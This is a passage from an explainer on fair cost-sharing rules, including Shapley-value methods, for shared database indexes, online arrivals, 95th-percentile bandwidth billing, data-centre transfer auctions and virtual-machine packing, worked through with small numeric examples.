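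SubstOn's advantage was largest when indexes were interchangeable. When each user would accept any of three indexes out of 12, SubstOn produced 3 times as much welfare as the regret-based method for six users and 1.63 times as much for 24. In a related test, SubstOn matched the regret-based method's welfare at costs 12.5 times as high, or 2.5 times as high when each user accepted three indexes out of only four.

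These results depend heavily on when users need the index. If they need it at the same time, their bids can cover its cost immediately, while the regret-based method makes them wait until enough regret has built up. When Upadhyaya and colleagues reduced the number of slots from 12 to 1, so that all six users needed the index together, AddOn's average advantage rose from 0.77 to 2.75, out of a total user value of 3. If the same users come one after another, AddOn may never receive enough bids in any slot to cover the cost. Upadhyaya and colleagues acknowledge that the regret-based method does better when service periods do not overlap.

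They also tested AddOn on the work of astronomers at the University of Washington, who trace how galaxies form in a simulated universe. The data consisted of 27 snapshots of the simulation, and for each one the provider could build a materialized view recording which particles belonged to which cluster. Two of the six users had workloads that astronomers had run. The other four had lighter versions, based on the astronomers' advice, that used every second or every fourth snapshot.

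Storing a view for a year cost $2.31 on average at Amazon's prices. The view of the last snapshot saved each user between 3 and 18 cents per run, and each of the other views saved about 1 cent. One user would need about 230 runs a year to recover the cost of one of these other views, while six users sharing it would need about 39 runs each.

Upadhyaya and colleagues divided the year into quarters and let each user stay for one or more consecutive quarters. They calculated the results for all million combinations of the ten possible stays among six users. On average, AddOn saved 28 to 47 per cent of what the users would have spent without any views, depending on how often they ran their workloads. The regret-based method saved 16 to 40 per cent. AddOn's advantage ranged from 18 per cent at 90 runs per user to 118 per cent at 40 runs, where the regret-based method left the provider with a loss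 almost as large as the total welfare it produced.

The amounts are small, and four of the six workloads are constructed. Upadhyaya and colleagues expected savings of tens of thousands of dollars for newer simulations, whose snapshots would be thousands of times larger. That estimate assumes that costs and savings grow in proportion to the data.

There is little evidence that anyone has adopted these rules. A citation index of major database conferences lists five later papers that cite *How to Price Shared Optimizations in the Cloud*, and judging by their titles, none describes a provider using AddOn. The closest in subject is a 2014 paper on fair costing for data sharing in a cloud data market. Upadhyaya, Balazinska and Suciu also worked on pricing the data itself. *Toward Practical Query Pricing with QueryMarket*, a 2013 paper by Koutris, Upadhyaya and colleagues, presented a system that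 avoids charging customers twice for information returned by more than one of the queries they buy over time.

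## Online cost sharing that rewards early arrival

A factory that makes shirts for several brands has to set up its production line no matter how many orders it fills. If the first brand to order pays for the set-up and later ones do not, each brand has a reason to let another order first, and the line may stand idle while they all wait. In *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for an online rule under which nobody gains by waiting.

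In this model, everyone who arrives gets the service, and users choose only when to arrive. They do not bid, unlike the database users who could hide until others had paid for an index. The manager knows the cost of serving any group of users who have arrived. After each arrival, the manager divides the cost of serving everyone so far, without knowing who will come next.

Zhang and colleagues make three demands:

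- No later increases: a user's share never rises when others join.
- No gain from waiting: if a user arrives later while the others keep their order, that user's final share is never lower.
- Shapley fairness: if all arrival orders are equally likely, each user's average final share is their Shapley value.

Some simple rules meet two of these demands and fail the third. If the last user to arrive pays everything, shares never rise later and nobody gains by waiting, but someone who added nothing to the bill may have to pay all of it. If users pay their marginal cost on arrival, their shares never change, and their average share over all arrival orders is the Shapley value by definition. But Ben would pay 24 for the machine if he signed up before Ana and nothing if he signed up after her, so he would wait. Charging marginal costs meets all three demands only if a user's marginal cost never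 falls as the group grows, which is the opposite of concavity.

### Recomputing the Shapley value

The manager could instead recalculate the Shapley value after each arrival. The final shares then do not depend on the arrival order, so users gain nothing by waiting, and each user's average share over all arrival orders equals their Shapley value.

If costs are concave, shares never rise either. When a newcomer is added at a random place in each of the hypothetical orders, an existing user's marginal cost stays the same if the newcomer comes after them and, by concavity, cannot rise if the newcomer comes before them. Ana, for example, would pay 36 when she signed up, 24 once Ben joined and still 24 after Cora joined. This rule does not reward early users, but it meets the demand about waiting, which requires only that they not be penalised.

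If the cost function is not concave, shares can rise. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three users in which the cost is 1 if A is present or if B and C both are, and 0 otherwise. An office might face this cost if its server has room for B's job or C's, but not both, and no room for A's. The office rents a large machine for 1 whenever the jobs do not fit.

Suppose the users arrive in the order B, C, A. B pays nothing at first. When C arrives, the office has to rent the machine, and B and C pay 1/2 each. When A arrives, under the Shapley value A pays 2/3 and B and C pay 1/6 each. A user who agreed to join for free might have stayed away if they had known that their charge could rise.

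### The shuffle rule

Zhang and colleagues first solve the problem for costs that are either 0 or 1. The manager keeps a list of users, whose order can differ from the order in which they arrived, and charges each user their marginal cost in the list's order.

1. The first user to arrive starts the list.
2. When someone new arrives, the manager looks for places in the list where the newcomer would raise the cost from 0 to 1. At such a place, the users ahead cost 0 by themselves and 1 together with the newcomer. If there are several, the newcomer takes the one nearest the front.
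3. If there is no such place, the newcomer goes directly ahead of the user who arrived just before them.
4. The manager reads the list from the front and charges the full cost to the user who raises it from 0 to 1. If the whole group costs 0, nobody pays.

Suppose the users of the office server arrive in the order A, B, C. A starts the list and pays 1. B cannot raise the cost from 0 to 1 in any position, because B alone costs nothing and the cost is already 1 after A. B therefore goes ahead of A, who still pays. C can raise the cost from 0 to 1 by going directly after B, because B and C together need the large machine. The list becomes B, C, A, and C now pays instead of A.

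| Arrival order | List after two arrivals | Who pays then | Final list | Who pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, A | A | B, C, A | C |
| A, C, B | C, A | A | C, B, A | B |
| B, A, C | A, B | A | C, A, B | A |
| B, C, A | B, C | C | A, B, C | A |
| C, A, B | A, C | A | B, A, C | A |
| C, B, A | C, B | B | A, C, B | A |

A pays in four of the six orders, B in one and C in one. Their average shares of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 equal their Shapley values. A also has a reason to come first, because it ends up paying nothing in the two orders that begin with A and the full cost in the other four.

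### Why the rule works

Each of the six orders of A, B and C appears exactly once among the final lists. If users pay their marginal costs in these lists, each user's average payment is therefore their average marginal cost over all orders, which is their Shapley value.

To prove this for any number of users, Zhang and colleagues show how to recover the arrival order from the final list. In the list B, C, A, for example, C pays although C alone would cost nothing. We read from the front until the users read so far would cost 1 if C joined them. This happens at B, and the user directly behind that point, here C, is always the latest arrival. Removing C leaves B, A, and A now pays. When the paying user would cost 1 alone, as A would, the latest arrival is at the front, so B came second and A first.

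This argument depends on the exact placement in step 3. Suppose the cost arises only if A and B are both present, so C never affects it, and the users arrive in the order A, B, C. Step 3 puts C directly ahead of B, which gives A, C, B. Putting C at the front would instead give C, A, B, but the arrival order A, C, B already leads to that list, so the two arrival orders could not be told apart.

Shares never rise later because a newcomer either takes over the bill or leaves it where it is. Suppose a newcomer who could not take over the bill passed it to an earlier user. Serving everyone up to and including that earlier user would then cost 0 without the newcomer and 1 with the newcomer. But then the newcomer could have taken the position directly behind the earlier user and taken over the bill, which contradicts the assumption.

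Nobody gains by waiting, because once a user has taken over the bill, all later arrivals go ahead of that user in the list. The user pays nothing if the users ahead already cost 1 on their own, which is more likely when there are more of them. Arriving earlier leaves at least as many users to arrive afterwards. The full proof compares arrival orders in which two neighbours swap places, and shows that a user who pays after arriving just before a neighbour would also pay after arriving just behind them.

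More than one rule meets the three demands, whereas Shapley's axioms single out one. Suppose users A to E arrive in alphabetical order, and a cost arises if A is present, if B and D are both present, or if C and E are both present. Under the shuffle rule, E ends up paying. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant that also meets all three demands but puts C behind B instead of ahead of B, so D pays instead.

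### Costs of any size

Most costs are not simply 0 or 1, but if a cost function never falls when a user joins, the manager can split it into parts in which each group costs either zero or one fixed amount. *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the method. The manager takes the smallest cost above zero, subtracts it from the cost of every group that has one, and repeats this until every cost is zero. Each subtraction gives one part, and Ana, Ben and Cora's machine has four.

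| Part of the cost | Groups that incur it |
|---|---|
| 24 | Any group |
| 12 | Groups with Ana or Cora |
| 24 | Groups with Cora and at least one other user |
| 12 | Groups with both Ana and Cora |

The manager applies the shuffle rule to each part separately and adds up the charges. The totals still satisfy Shapley fairness because the Shapley value is additive, and they still meet the other two demands because no part is negative. The manager does not need to know the future. Before Cora signs up, only the first two parts exist, and her arrival does not change how they apply to Ana and Ben.

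In the table, arriving means signing up, which users can do before their service periods begin.

| Order of signing up | Ana | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cora | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Ana, Cora, Ben | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Ben, Ana, Cora | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Ben, Cora, Ana | 48 | 0 | 24 |
| Cora, Ana, Ben | 24 | 48 | 0 |
| Cora, Ben, Ana | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **24** | **12** | **36** |

The calculation can be long because there can be as many parts as groups. Zhang and colleagues leave finding a faster method to future work.

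### Fair on average, unequal in any one order

The averages in the table are right, but none of the six rows looks fair. Cora shares no days with anyone and could hire the machine alone for 36, yet she pays 72 if she signs up last and nothing if she signs up first. Recomputing the Shapley value would give charges of 24, 12 and 36 in every order. Recomputing also meets all three demands here, because the daily charge is concave. The shuffle rule is therefore useful mainly for costs that are not concave.

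The problem is clearest with a plain set-up cost. Every newcomer goes to the front of the list, so the last to arrive pays everything. If ten users share an index that costs 60, each pays 60 on arrival, and all but the last get it back when the next user arrives. If the arrival order is random, each user is equally likely to be last, so each user's average charge is 6, but in any one order one user ends up paying 60 and the other nine pay nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one user may pay the entire cost.

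Average costs would matter more to users who share a facility every month and arrive in a different order each time. But a firm that always signs up last because its customers order late will pay the set-up cost every month. Shapley fairness does not protect this firm, since it applies only when all arrival orders are equally likely.

The last user may also refuse to join. In the office example, C arrives after A and B and pays 1, although C's job would cost nothing alone and adds nothing to the cost of serving A and B. The requirement that shares never rise protects users only after they have joined. The model assumes that everyone joins eventually and covers only whether they prefer to join sooner or later.

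Some of this inequality is avoidable. In the office example, until all three have arrived, the manager could charge the full cost to A if A is present, or to the later of B and C if only those two have arrived. Once all three have arrived, A would pay 2/3, the later of B and C would pay 1/3, and the other would pay nothing. These charges meet all three demands, and no final charge exceeds 2/3. Zhang and colleagues name a fairer division within each arrival order as a goal for future work.

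### Refunds and departures

Earlier users' shares can fall when someone new arrives, even though Zhang and colleagues describe the division after each arrival as irrevocable. The manager must therefore either refund earlier payers or delay billing until no one else can arrive.

The model has arrivals but no departures, so everyone is still there to receive a refund. Suppose Ana and then Ben sign up, and they pay 12 and 24 when they leave on day 3. If Cora signs up on day 4, the shuffle rule charges her 72, and the manager has to find Ana and Ben to return their money. If the manager treats their payments as final, Cora owes only the remaining 36, and the averages no longer match the Shapley value.

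Splitting a daily charge equally in each period avoids these refunds. But later users can contribute to a set-up cost only if the manager refunds earlier ones, whether by recomputing the Shapley value or by using the shuffle rule.

### Why sharing gains is harder

Before the work on costs, Ge and colleagues studied how to divide a project's growing value among people who join one after another, such as investors in a start-up. Their requirements are the same as those for costs, with the direction reversed. Nobody's share should fall as others join, nobody should receive more by arriving later, and each person's average share over random arrival orders should be their Shapley value.

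For gains, no rule can always meet all three. Suppose a project is worth 1 if C works with A or B or both, and nothing otherwise. C's Shapley value is 4/6, so C must receive a total of 4 over the six arrival orders.

If A and C are the first two to arrive, they create the whole value before B arrives. Shapley fairness between the two of them gives C half on average, or a total of 1 over the orders A, C, B and C, A, B. B's arrival cannot change this, because it adds no value and nobody's share may fall. Likewise, C receives a total of 1 over the two orders in which B and C are the first two. C's total over all six orders must be 4, which leaves 2 for the two orders in which C comes last, so C must receive the whole value in each. C would then do better to wait, since arriving earlier brings only half on average.

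If the 1 were a cost instead of a gain, the averages would also require C to bear all of it when arriving last. This is not a problem for costs, because it discourages waiting.

Ge and colleagues prove that, for gains of 0 or 1, the demands conflict exactly when some group has only one indispensable member, without whom it would produce nothing, and that person produces nothing alone. C is such a person here, because A and B can replace each other. In all other cases, giving the whole value, when it appears, to the indispensable member who arrived first meets the demands. For larger gains, they split the value into all-or-nothing parts and apply this rule to each, which meets all the demands if they don't conflict in any part.

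Zhao (2025), in *Incentives for Early Arrival*, explains why this rule for sharing gains can't simply be applied in reverse to costs. The rule sometimes gives the value a newcomer creates to someone who arrived earlier, and that person will welcome it. Passing back a newcomer's cost in the same way could raise the share of someone who has already joined. Zhao also questions whether people would consider the rule for gains fair when only one arrival order occurs, and suggests experiments to find out.

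### Two responses

*Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* (Aziz, Guo and Sun, 2025) gives up Shapley fairness but still requires that shares never fall and that nobody gains by arriving later. It adds three conditions. A newcomer who increases the value must immediately receive part of the increase. Earlier members whom the group cannot do without must also receive part of it. Anyone who so far adds nothing to any group must have received nothing.

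One rule that meets these conditions splits each increase equally among everyone who contributes to at least one group. But finding those people can require checking exponentially many groups, and Aziz and colleagues prove that every equal-split rule that meets the conditions has this problem. They instead split the increase unequally. The manager goes through the members from latest to earliest arrival and drops anyone whose removal leaves the value unchanged. If t people are present, each person not dropped receives 1/t of the increase, and the earliest of them also receives the rest. This takes about n² checks.

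In the project that needs C and one other person, C receives 1/2 when arriving first or second and 1/3 when arriving last, so C no longer gains by waiting. But C's average share is 4/9, compared with a Shapley value of 2/3, even though C is the only person the project cannot do without.

Ge, Zhang and Zhao, in *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (2026), keep Shapley fairness and try to make the division more equal within each order. They consider only gains of 0 or 1 for which all the demands can be met. Splitting the value equally among the indispensable members can reward a member for arriving late. Suppose a project needs A, B and either C or D, and people arrive in the order C, A, B, D. When B completes the project, A, B and C receive 1/3 each. If B waits until D has arrived, C and D can replace each other, so only A and B are indispensable and B receives 1/2.

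To prevent this, the rule in *Fair Incentives* bases B's share on how early B could have arrived and still completed the project. B could have come directly after A, when three people were indispensable, so B receives 1/3 even after waiting for D. A receives the other 2/3. Under the earlier rule of Ge and colleagues, A would have received everything.

Ge, Zhang and Zhao measure the straight-line distance between the shares in an order and the Shapley value. Their rule has the smallest average distance among rules that meet all the demands, ignore users' names and never give the earlier of two interchangeable users less than the later one. No rule can have the smallest distance in every order, because the Shapley value changes as users arrive. When C, A and B have joined, the Shapley value is 1/3 for each, and they receive these amounts. Once D joins, it becomes 5/12 each for A and B and 1/12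 each for C and D, but C has already received 1/3.

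## Internet bandwidth billed on peak traffic

Ana, Ben and Cora's machine cost 12 a day however many people used it, so an overlap saved money. When the cost depends on peak use, an overlap can raise it. Suppose each of them needs one unit of capacity on a network link, on the same days as before, and the supplier sells capacity only for the whole six days, at 12 a unit. Ana and Ben overlap on days 2 and 3, so they need two units, which cost 24. Cora doesn't need a third, because she can use a unit that Ana or Ben has finished with.

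Every group needs one unit, and only a group that includes both Ana and Ben needs a second. The Shapley value is additive, so we can divide the cost of each unit separately. All three users split the cost of the first unit equally, and Ana and Ben split the cost of the second equally.

| | Ana | Ben | Cora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Second unit | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
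| **Shapley value** | **10** | **10** | **4** | **24** |
| In proportion to days used | 9 | 6 | 9 | 24 |

Under the proportional rule, Cora pays as much as Ana, although nobody needs a second unit on Cora's days. Ben pays the least, although one unit would be enough without him. Under the Shapley value, the length of a stay matters only if it changes which users overlap. Ana would still pay 10 if she came only on day 2. If she came only on day 1, one unit would serve everybody and each user would pay 4.

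This cost function is not concave, because Ana adds nothing to the cost of serving Cora but adds 12 to the cost of serving Ben and Cora. The Shapley value is also outside the core, because Ana and Cora together pay 14 but could share a single unit for 12. In the only core division, Ana and Ben pay 12 each and Cora pays nothing, because Ana and Ben compete to share a unit with her, as two users competed for the flexible one in a postal example. If nobody can leave, Cora's Shapley charge of 4 seems easier to defend than charging her nothing, since she would need her own unit if the others were not there.

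The manager also has to wait until the end of the six days to calculate anyone's final share, because later arrivals can change it. If the bill were settled on day 3, before Cora arrives, Ana and Ben would pay 12 each. If Cora then came with two more users who also needed days 4 to 6, the group would need three units. Ana and Ben's Shapley shares would fall to 4.20 each, and the three later users would pay 9.20 each.

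### Discarding the busiest slots

Most internet service providers (ISPs) pay a larger provider to carry their traffic to and from the rest of the internet, a service called transit. The larger provider usually bills for a rate slightly below the customer's peak. Reddyvari Raja, Dhamdhere and colleagues describe the standard method in *Volume-based Transit Pricing*. The provider measures a customer's traffic in every five-minute slot of the month, discards the busiest 5 per cent of slots, and bills for the highest remaining rate, known as the 95th percentile. A 30-day month has 8,640 slots, so the provider discards 432, or 36 hours of traffic.

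The method is simple, uses measurements that providers already collect, and spares customers from paying for a few bursts. Some providers calculate a percentile for incoming and outgoing traffic separately and bill for the larger, while others first take the larger of the two in each slot. In ten years of data from SWITCH, the Swiss research and academic network, the second version made little difference for a typical customer but raised one bill by 20 per cent. *Metrics for Assessing Changes in Flow-based Networks* (Rzepka and Chołda, 2025) cites a finding that the length of the slots can also change the result by up to about 40 per cent.

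Discarding slots can also penalise users who join together. Suppose a billing period has 100 slots, and two users each send 100 megabits per second (Mbps) in four slots and nothing in the rest, with no busy slots in common. The provider discards the five busiest slots and bills for the sixth busiest.

| Users | Busy slots | Rate in the sixth-busiest slot | Bill at $10 per Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
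| Either user alone | 4 | 0 | $0 |
| Both together | 8 | 100 Mbps | $1,000 |

In a random order, the first user adds nothing and the second adds $1,000, so the Shapley value charges each $500. Each would pay nothing alone, but any division of the $1,000 charges at least one of them more than that, so the core is empty. Billing on the true maximum cannot cause this problem, because the peak of combined traffic never exceeds the sum of the separate peaks.

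Castro, Stanojevic and Gorinsky (2014), in *Using Tuangou to Reduce IP Transit Costs*, give almost the same example in a footnote and call such cases extremely unlikely in practice. They compared every pair of ISPs at the Budapest Internet Exchange, a site where networks swap traffic directly, and concluded that the combined percentile is almost always lower than the sum of the separate ones. Reddyvari Raja and colleagues treat it as trivial that the separate percentiles add up to at least the combined one, but the two bursting users are a counterexample. The assumption seems safe for networks whose traffic rises and falls every day, but it is less safe for customers who mostly send an occasional large backup.

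### Buying transit together

Where the assumption holds, ISPs can save money by buying transit as a group. Castro and colleagues give an example of three ISPs whose billable peaks are 379, 130 and 362 Mbps. Buying separately at $10 per Mbps, they would pay $8,710 in total. Their combined peak is 712 Mbps, because they are not all busiest at the same time. A group of that size qualifies for a larger contract that costs $5,000. The lower peak accounts for $1,590 of the $3,710 they save, and the bulk discount accounts for the rest.

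Castro and colleagues proposed using the Shapley value to divide such a bill and tested it on 264 ISPs at six European exchanges. The exchanges publish the traffic that members swap with each other, but not their members' transit traffic. Castro and colleagues concluded from four academic networks that publish both that the two follow similar daily patterns. For most of the analysis, they estimated transit traffic as 1.5 times the exchange traffic.

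If all members of an exchange bought transit together, they would save 8 to 56 per cent, depending on the exchange and on how the contract counted the two directions of traffic. Under the Shapley value, larger ISPs tended to save more dollars but a smaller fraction of their bills, because they already paid the lowest prices. Small groups achieved much of the saving. Some ISPs would save more in a small group than in the full group, so the full group may break up.

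### Estimating the value by sampling

Computing the Shapley value for Birmingham's runway took only eleven divisions, because a runway built for larger aircraft also serves smaller ones. Percentile billing has no such shortcut. The 62 networks at the Budapest internet exchange in 2013 could form about 4.6 quintillion groups, and the calculation would need the 95th percentile of each group's combined traffic.

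In *On Economic Heavy Hitters* (2010), Rade Stanojevic, Nikolaos Laoutaris and Pablo Rodriguez used the Shapley value to measure how much each broadband customer contributed to an access provider's costs. They defined the cost of a group of customers as the 95th percentile of its combined traffic. They averaged over a random sample of the possible orders of customers rather than all of them.

For each sampled order, the manager adds the users one at a time, recalculates the bill after each addition, and records the change as that user's marginal cost. With 62 networks and 1,000 orders, this takes 62,000 percentile calculations. The estimates are correct on average. If all the estimates come from the same orders, they also add up to exactly the total cost, because the marginal costs in each order do.

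The sampling error depends on how much a user's marginal cost varies between orders. In the peak example, Cora adds 12 if she comes first and nothing otherwise. An estimate of her charge of 4 from a sample of 1,000 orders would typically be off by about 0.18, or 4 to 5 per cent. Four times as many orders would halve the error. Castro and colleagues found errors below 1 per cent for every ISP in their data, and Gorinsky (2011), in *CIPT*, gives the sample size as 1,000 orders. An ISP's marginal cost presumably varies less than Cora's, since most ISPs add some traffic to the peak wherever they come in the order.

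Later methods need fewer orders for the same accuracy. According to *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026), exact calculation is #P-hard in general, which means nobody knows a fast method that works for every cost function. The paper lists several ways to improve the sampling, such as drawing a planned number of samples for each group size. Another is to use each sampled order together with its reverse. With the machine's original daily charge, averaging the order Ana, Ben, Cora with its reverse gives the exact shares. *Shapley Values* (2025), which studies such pairs, also proves that if a cost splits into parts that concern separate groups of users, any single order gives the correct total for each group. For example, Ana and Ben together pay 36 for the machine in every order.

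Rzepka and Chołda avoid sampling by treating the traffic they want to assess as one user and all other traffic as a second. The first user's Shapley value is then the average of its cost alone and the cost it adds to the rest. This is a quick way to see which traffic strains a network, but it can't be used for billing because the shares may not add up to the total cost. In the peak example, assessing each user in turn gives 12 for Ana, 12 for Ben and 6 for Cora, a total of 30 for capacity that costs 24.

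### Cost and volume

A user's share of a peak cost can be far from their share of the data. In *A Shapley-value Mechanism for Bandwidth On Demand between Datacenters*, Shi, Wu and Li give an example with two users of one link over ten slots. The first sends 35 units of data and the second only 12, but each has a peak of 6 units in a single slot. Their combined peak is 10. If the ISP charges for the highest slot, each user adds 6 when counted first and 4 when counted second, so each pays the average, 5. If they split the charge in proportion to volume, they would pay about 7.45 and 2.55.

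Percentile billing also separates cost from volume, but the charge does not depend on when a customer's peaks occur. If the supplier billed Ana, Ben and Cora on their own peaks, each would pay 12, or 8 if the supplier scaled the charges down to the actual cost. Cora would pay the same as Ana and Ben, whose overlap requires the second unit.

Reddyvari Raja and colleagues found both effects in real traffic. In the last four years of the SWITCH data, ending in 2012, the 95th percentile was on average 3.25 to 4 times the mean rate for networks that mostly received data, and 2 to 3 times for those that mostly sent it. Receivers therefore had a higher billable rate for the same volume. About 16 per cent of the networks had comparatively low billable rates even though their busy periods largely coincided with those of SWITCH as a whole. Another 15 per cent had comparatively high billable rates even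 though their busy periods largely fell at other times.

They also calculated, for each network, the percentile of its own traffic that would make its bill equal its Shapley share. These percentiles differed widely from 95. But they considered the Shapley value too complex for routine billing and proposed a simpler measure, the provision ratio. This is a customer's average traffic in the provider's busiest slots divided by the customer's own 95th percentile. In 75 to 89 per cent of pairs of networks, the one with the higher provision ratio also had the higher Shapley percentile. In the peak example, if each user's own peak replaced the 95th percentile, the ratio would be 1 for Ana and Ben and 0 for Cora, which is closer to the core division than to the Shapley value.

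A provider can also use the Shapley value to set a price for each time slot. *TARDIS* (2014) adds an imaginary user who sends a tiny amount of data in one slot, and calculates this user's average marginal cost per unit. If the supplier in the peak example sold capacity in fractions, the price would be 5 on day 1, 11 on days 2 and 3, and 6 on days 4 to 6. A user who could send data on any day would choose day 1. Day 1 has a price even though the link has spare capacity, because the imaginary user comes before Ben in some orders, and without Ben's traffic day 1 can be among the busiest days.

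### An auction for traffic between data centres

Shi and colleagues wanted a price that users would see before they sent anything. In their model, a cloud provider rents links between its data centres from an ISP, which charges for either the 95th percentile or the maximum of the traffic on each link. A user asks the provider to move a given amount of data by a deadline and bids what the transfer is worth.

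The Shapley value mechanism that Moulin and Shenker analysed, in which users drop out until the remaining bids cover their charges, is not truthful here because peak costs are not concave. Suppose the capacity in the peak example is worth 7 each to Ana and Ben and 20 to Cora. If all three bid truthfully, the charges are 10, 10 and 4, and Ana and Ben both drop out. But if Ana bids 10, only Ben drops out, and Ana and Cora share one unit for 6 each, so Ana gains 1 by exaggerating.

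Shi and colleagues therefore calculate the charges only once. In the offline version, the provider knows every request for the whole period in advance:

1. The provider schedules all the requests as if it were going to accept them.
2. It estimates each user's Shapley share of the resulting ISP charge from sampled orders.
3. It multiplies each share by a fixed factor, accepts every user whose bid is at least that amount, and charges them that amount.
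4. It reschedules the accepted traffic to lower the peak.

A user's own bid has no effect on the price, so an honest bid is best whatever the others bid. This assumes the provider already knows the true data sizes and deadlines.

If charges are calculated only once, the accepted users may not cover the cost. With a factor of 1, Ana and Ben would decline, and Cora would pay 4 for a unit that costs 12. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. With a factor of 2, for instance, they assume that users who value the service at less than double their share account for at most half of the total cost. The remaining users then account for at least half and pay double their shares, so their payments cover the total cost.

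The guarantee on total welfare also depends on the requests together being worth much more than the ISP's charge. If they are worth at least δ times the charge and the factor is γ, the best possible welfare is at most δ/(δ − γ) times what the auction achieves. With δ = 10 and γ = 2, this is 1.25. A provider that accepted everyone without charging anything would have a better guarantee, δ/(δ − 1), or about 1.11, because refusing anyone is usually a mistake when the requests are worth ten times their cost. The auction's main contribution is therefore to recover the cost with truthful prices.

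### Setting the price on arrival

In the online version, the provider answers each request as it comes. It spreads the data evenly over the slots before the deadline and calculates the newcomer's Shapley share among the users who have arrived so far. It then scales this share to allow for later arrivals:

estimated share = share so far × (expected final cost / cost so far) × (time elapsed / length of period)

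Suppose a request arrives a quarter of the way through the month, when the cost so far is 100 and the request's share of it is 8. If the provider expects the final cost to be 160, the estimated final share is 8 × 1.6 × 0.25, or 3.20. The factor of 0.25 is included because the provider expects four times as many users to share the bill by the end of the month.

The user pays a fixed amount on arrival, so nobody is owed a refund and the provider bears the risk of a bad forecast. The auction recovers its cost only on average, and only if the estimates are right on average. Shi and colleagues prove that exaggerating the data size does not help a user either. In an extended version, the provider tries every finishing time up to the deadline and charges for the cheapest. A user then has no reason to state a false deadline, but the welfare guarantee no longer applies. The proofs do not cover users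 who delay a request hoping for a lower estimate, as B did to avoid the first week's bill for a database index.

Shi and colleagues tested the auction on a model of Google's network, with 12 data centres and 16 links. They based half of the runs on Wikipedia page views and half on random data sizes, and drew users' values so that δ was 10. They measured results only under the maximum charge, because the best schedule under the 95th percentile was too hard to compute. Both versions did better on average than the bound of 1.25. At the same level of welfare, the offline auction earned the provider much more than a flat price per byte. Raising the factor γ increased revenue and reduced welfare, but increases beyond about 5 added little revenue.

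In simulations, spreading each transfer evenly led to ISP charges around twice the lowest possible, well below the worst case. With deadlines of up to 100 slots and link prices that differ by a factor of two, the theoretical limit is about 21 times the lowest possible charge. The simulations used invented values, so nobody had to decide what a real transfer was worth.

### Current billing

Providers still bill for transit much as they did when these studies appeared. In 2025 Rzepka and Chołda called the 95th percentile of five-minute readings an industry standard. Cloudflare calculates usage of its Magic Transit service from the 95th percentile, according to its *Bandwidth measurement*, updated in August 2026. The network provider Zenlayer's *Burstable 95th* describes readings typically taken five minutes apart, with incoming and outgoing traffic sampled separately.

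Cloud companies generally charge by volume instead. When Shi and colleagues wrote, Amazon charged a flat rate per gigabyte. *Network Cost Monitoring and 95th Percentile Billing*, a guide from the network monitoring vendor Kentik, describes per-gigabyte charges for traffic that leaves a cloud or crosses between its zones and regions. A flat rate gives customers no reason to avoid the busiest hours.

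Guifi.net, a community network, uses a rule that comes closer to the Shapley value. Each participant pays an equal membership fee, and they divide the remaining transit cost in proportion to use. *On the Guifinet Community Network Economics* analysed the results after more than 20 participants had shared costs this way for almost a decade. It found that the charges were similar to Shapley shares, although the participants never have to calculate a marginal cost.

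## Virtual machines packed onto shared servers

Cloud companies rent out computing power as virtual machines, simulated computers that can share a physical server. Customers usually pay a fixed hourly price for a machine of a given size, but the provider's cost also depends on how well the machines fit together. A virtual machine that fits into the spare capacity of a running server adds very little cost, while one that doesn't fit on any running server requires another server.

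Suppose a server costs 12 a day and three jobs, A, B and C, each need a whole server for half a day. If all three must run in the morning, they need three servers. If C can also run in the afternoon, two are enough, because C can use a server after A or B has finished.

| Jobs that can run at either time | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
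| B and C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

When only C can move, the Shapley charges are the same as on Ana, Ben and Cora's network link, because only groups that contain both A and B need a second server. C's flexibility lowers the total cost by 12 and C's own charge by 8, to 4. C would pay the same if it could run only in the afternoon, so the lower charge rewards C for avoiding the busy half of the day, whether or not it could have run then.

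If B can move too, any two jobs fit on one server, so all three pay the same. The total cost does not change, but C pays 4 more because it is no longer the only job that can use the idle afternoon.

### How users describe their flexibility

*Dynamic Pricing For Efficient Workload Colocation* (Ishakian, Sweha and colleagues, 2011) presents a framework that prices jobs in this way. Each user describes a workload as a set of tasks joined by arrows. Each task has a duration and a list of the resources, such as processing power and memory, that it needs in each time slot. An arrow means that one task must finish before another starts, and the arrow's number gives the longest delay the user will accept between them. The user also states an earliest start and a deadline for the whole workload.

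A web server is a single task that runs for 24 hours on the same machine, so it has no flexibility. A backup might consist of six tasks with no arrows between them, so they can run in any order before the deadline.

The provider's cost for each server it runs is

hourly cost = fixed charge + electricity price × (0.6 + 0.4 × fraction of capacity in use)

where the electricity price is the cost of an hour at full load. An idle server still draws about 60 per cent of its full power, so one full server costs much less than two half-empty ones. The model assumes that jobs on the same server do not slow each other down.

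Finding the cheapest schedule is a version of bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible. No known method solves every large case quickly, so the framework uses a step-by-step search:

1. The provider assigns the workloads to servers at random, respecting every user's constraints.
2. It compares each workload's current cost with its "utopian" cost, which covers only the capacity the workload uses, at the cheapest electricity price between its start and deadline.
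3. It takes the workload with the highest ratio of current to utopian cost and looks for the place where that ratio would be lowest. If the move lowers the total cost, the provider makes it and returns to step 2.
4. Otherwise it tries the workload with the next highest ratio, and it stops when no move helps.

To divide the bill, the provider estimates the Shapley value from a random sample of the orders in which users could join. For each order, it must compute a new packing every time a user joins.

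### Who paid more in the simulations

Ishakian and colleagues simulated a 24-hour day in which each server cost 10 cents an hour plus electricity, priced at an American utility's average rates for August 2011. A fully loaded server used at most about 3 cents of electricity an hour, so filling servers mattered more than moving work to hours with cheaper electricity.

To test the search, the researchers divided full servers into workloads, so that they knew a perfect packing existed. The search came within about 10 per cent of it, and closer with more servers.

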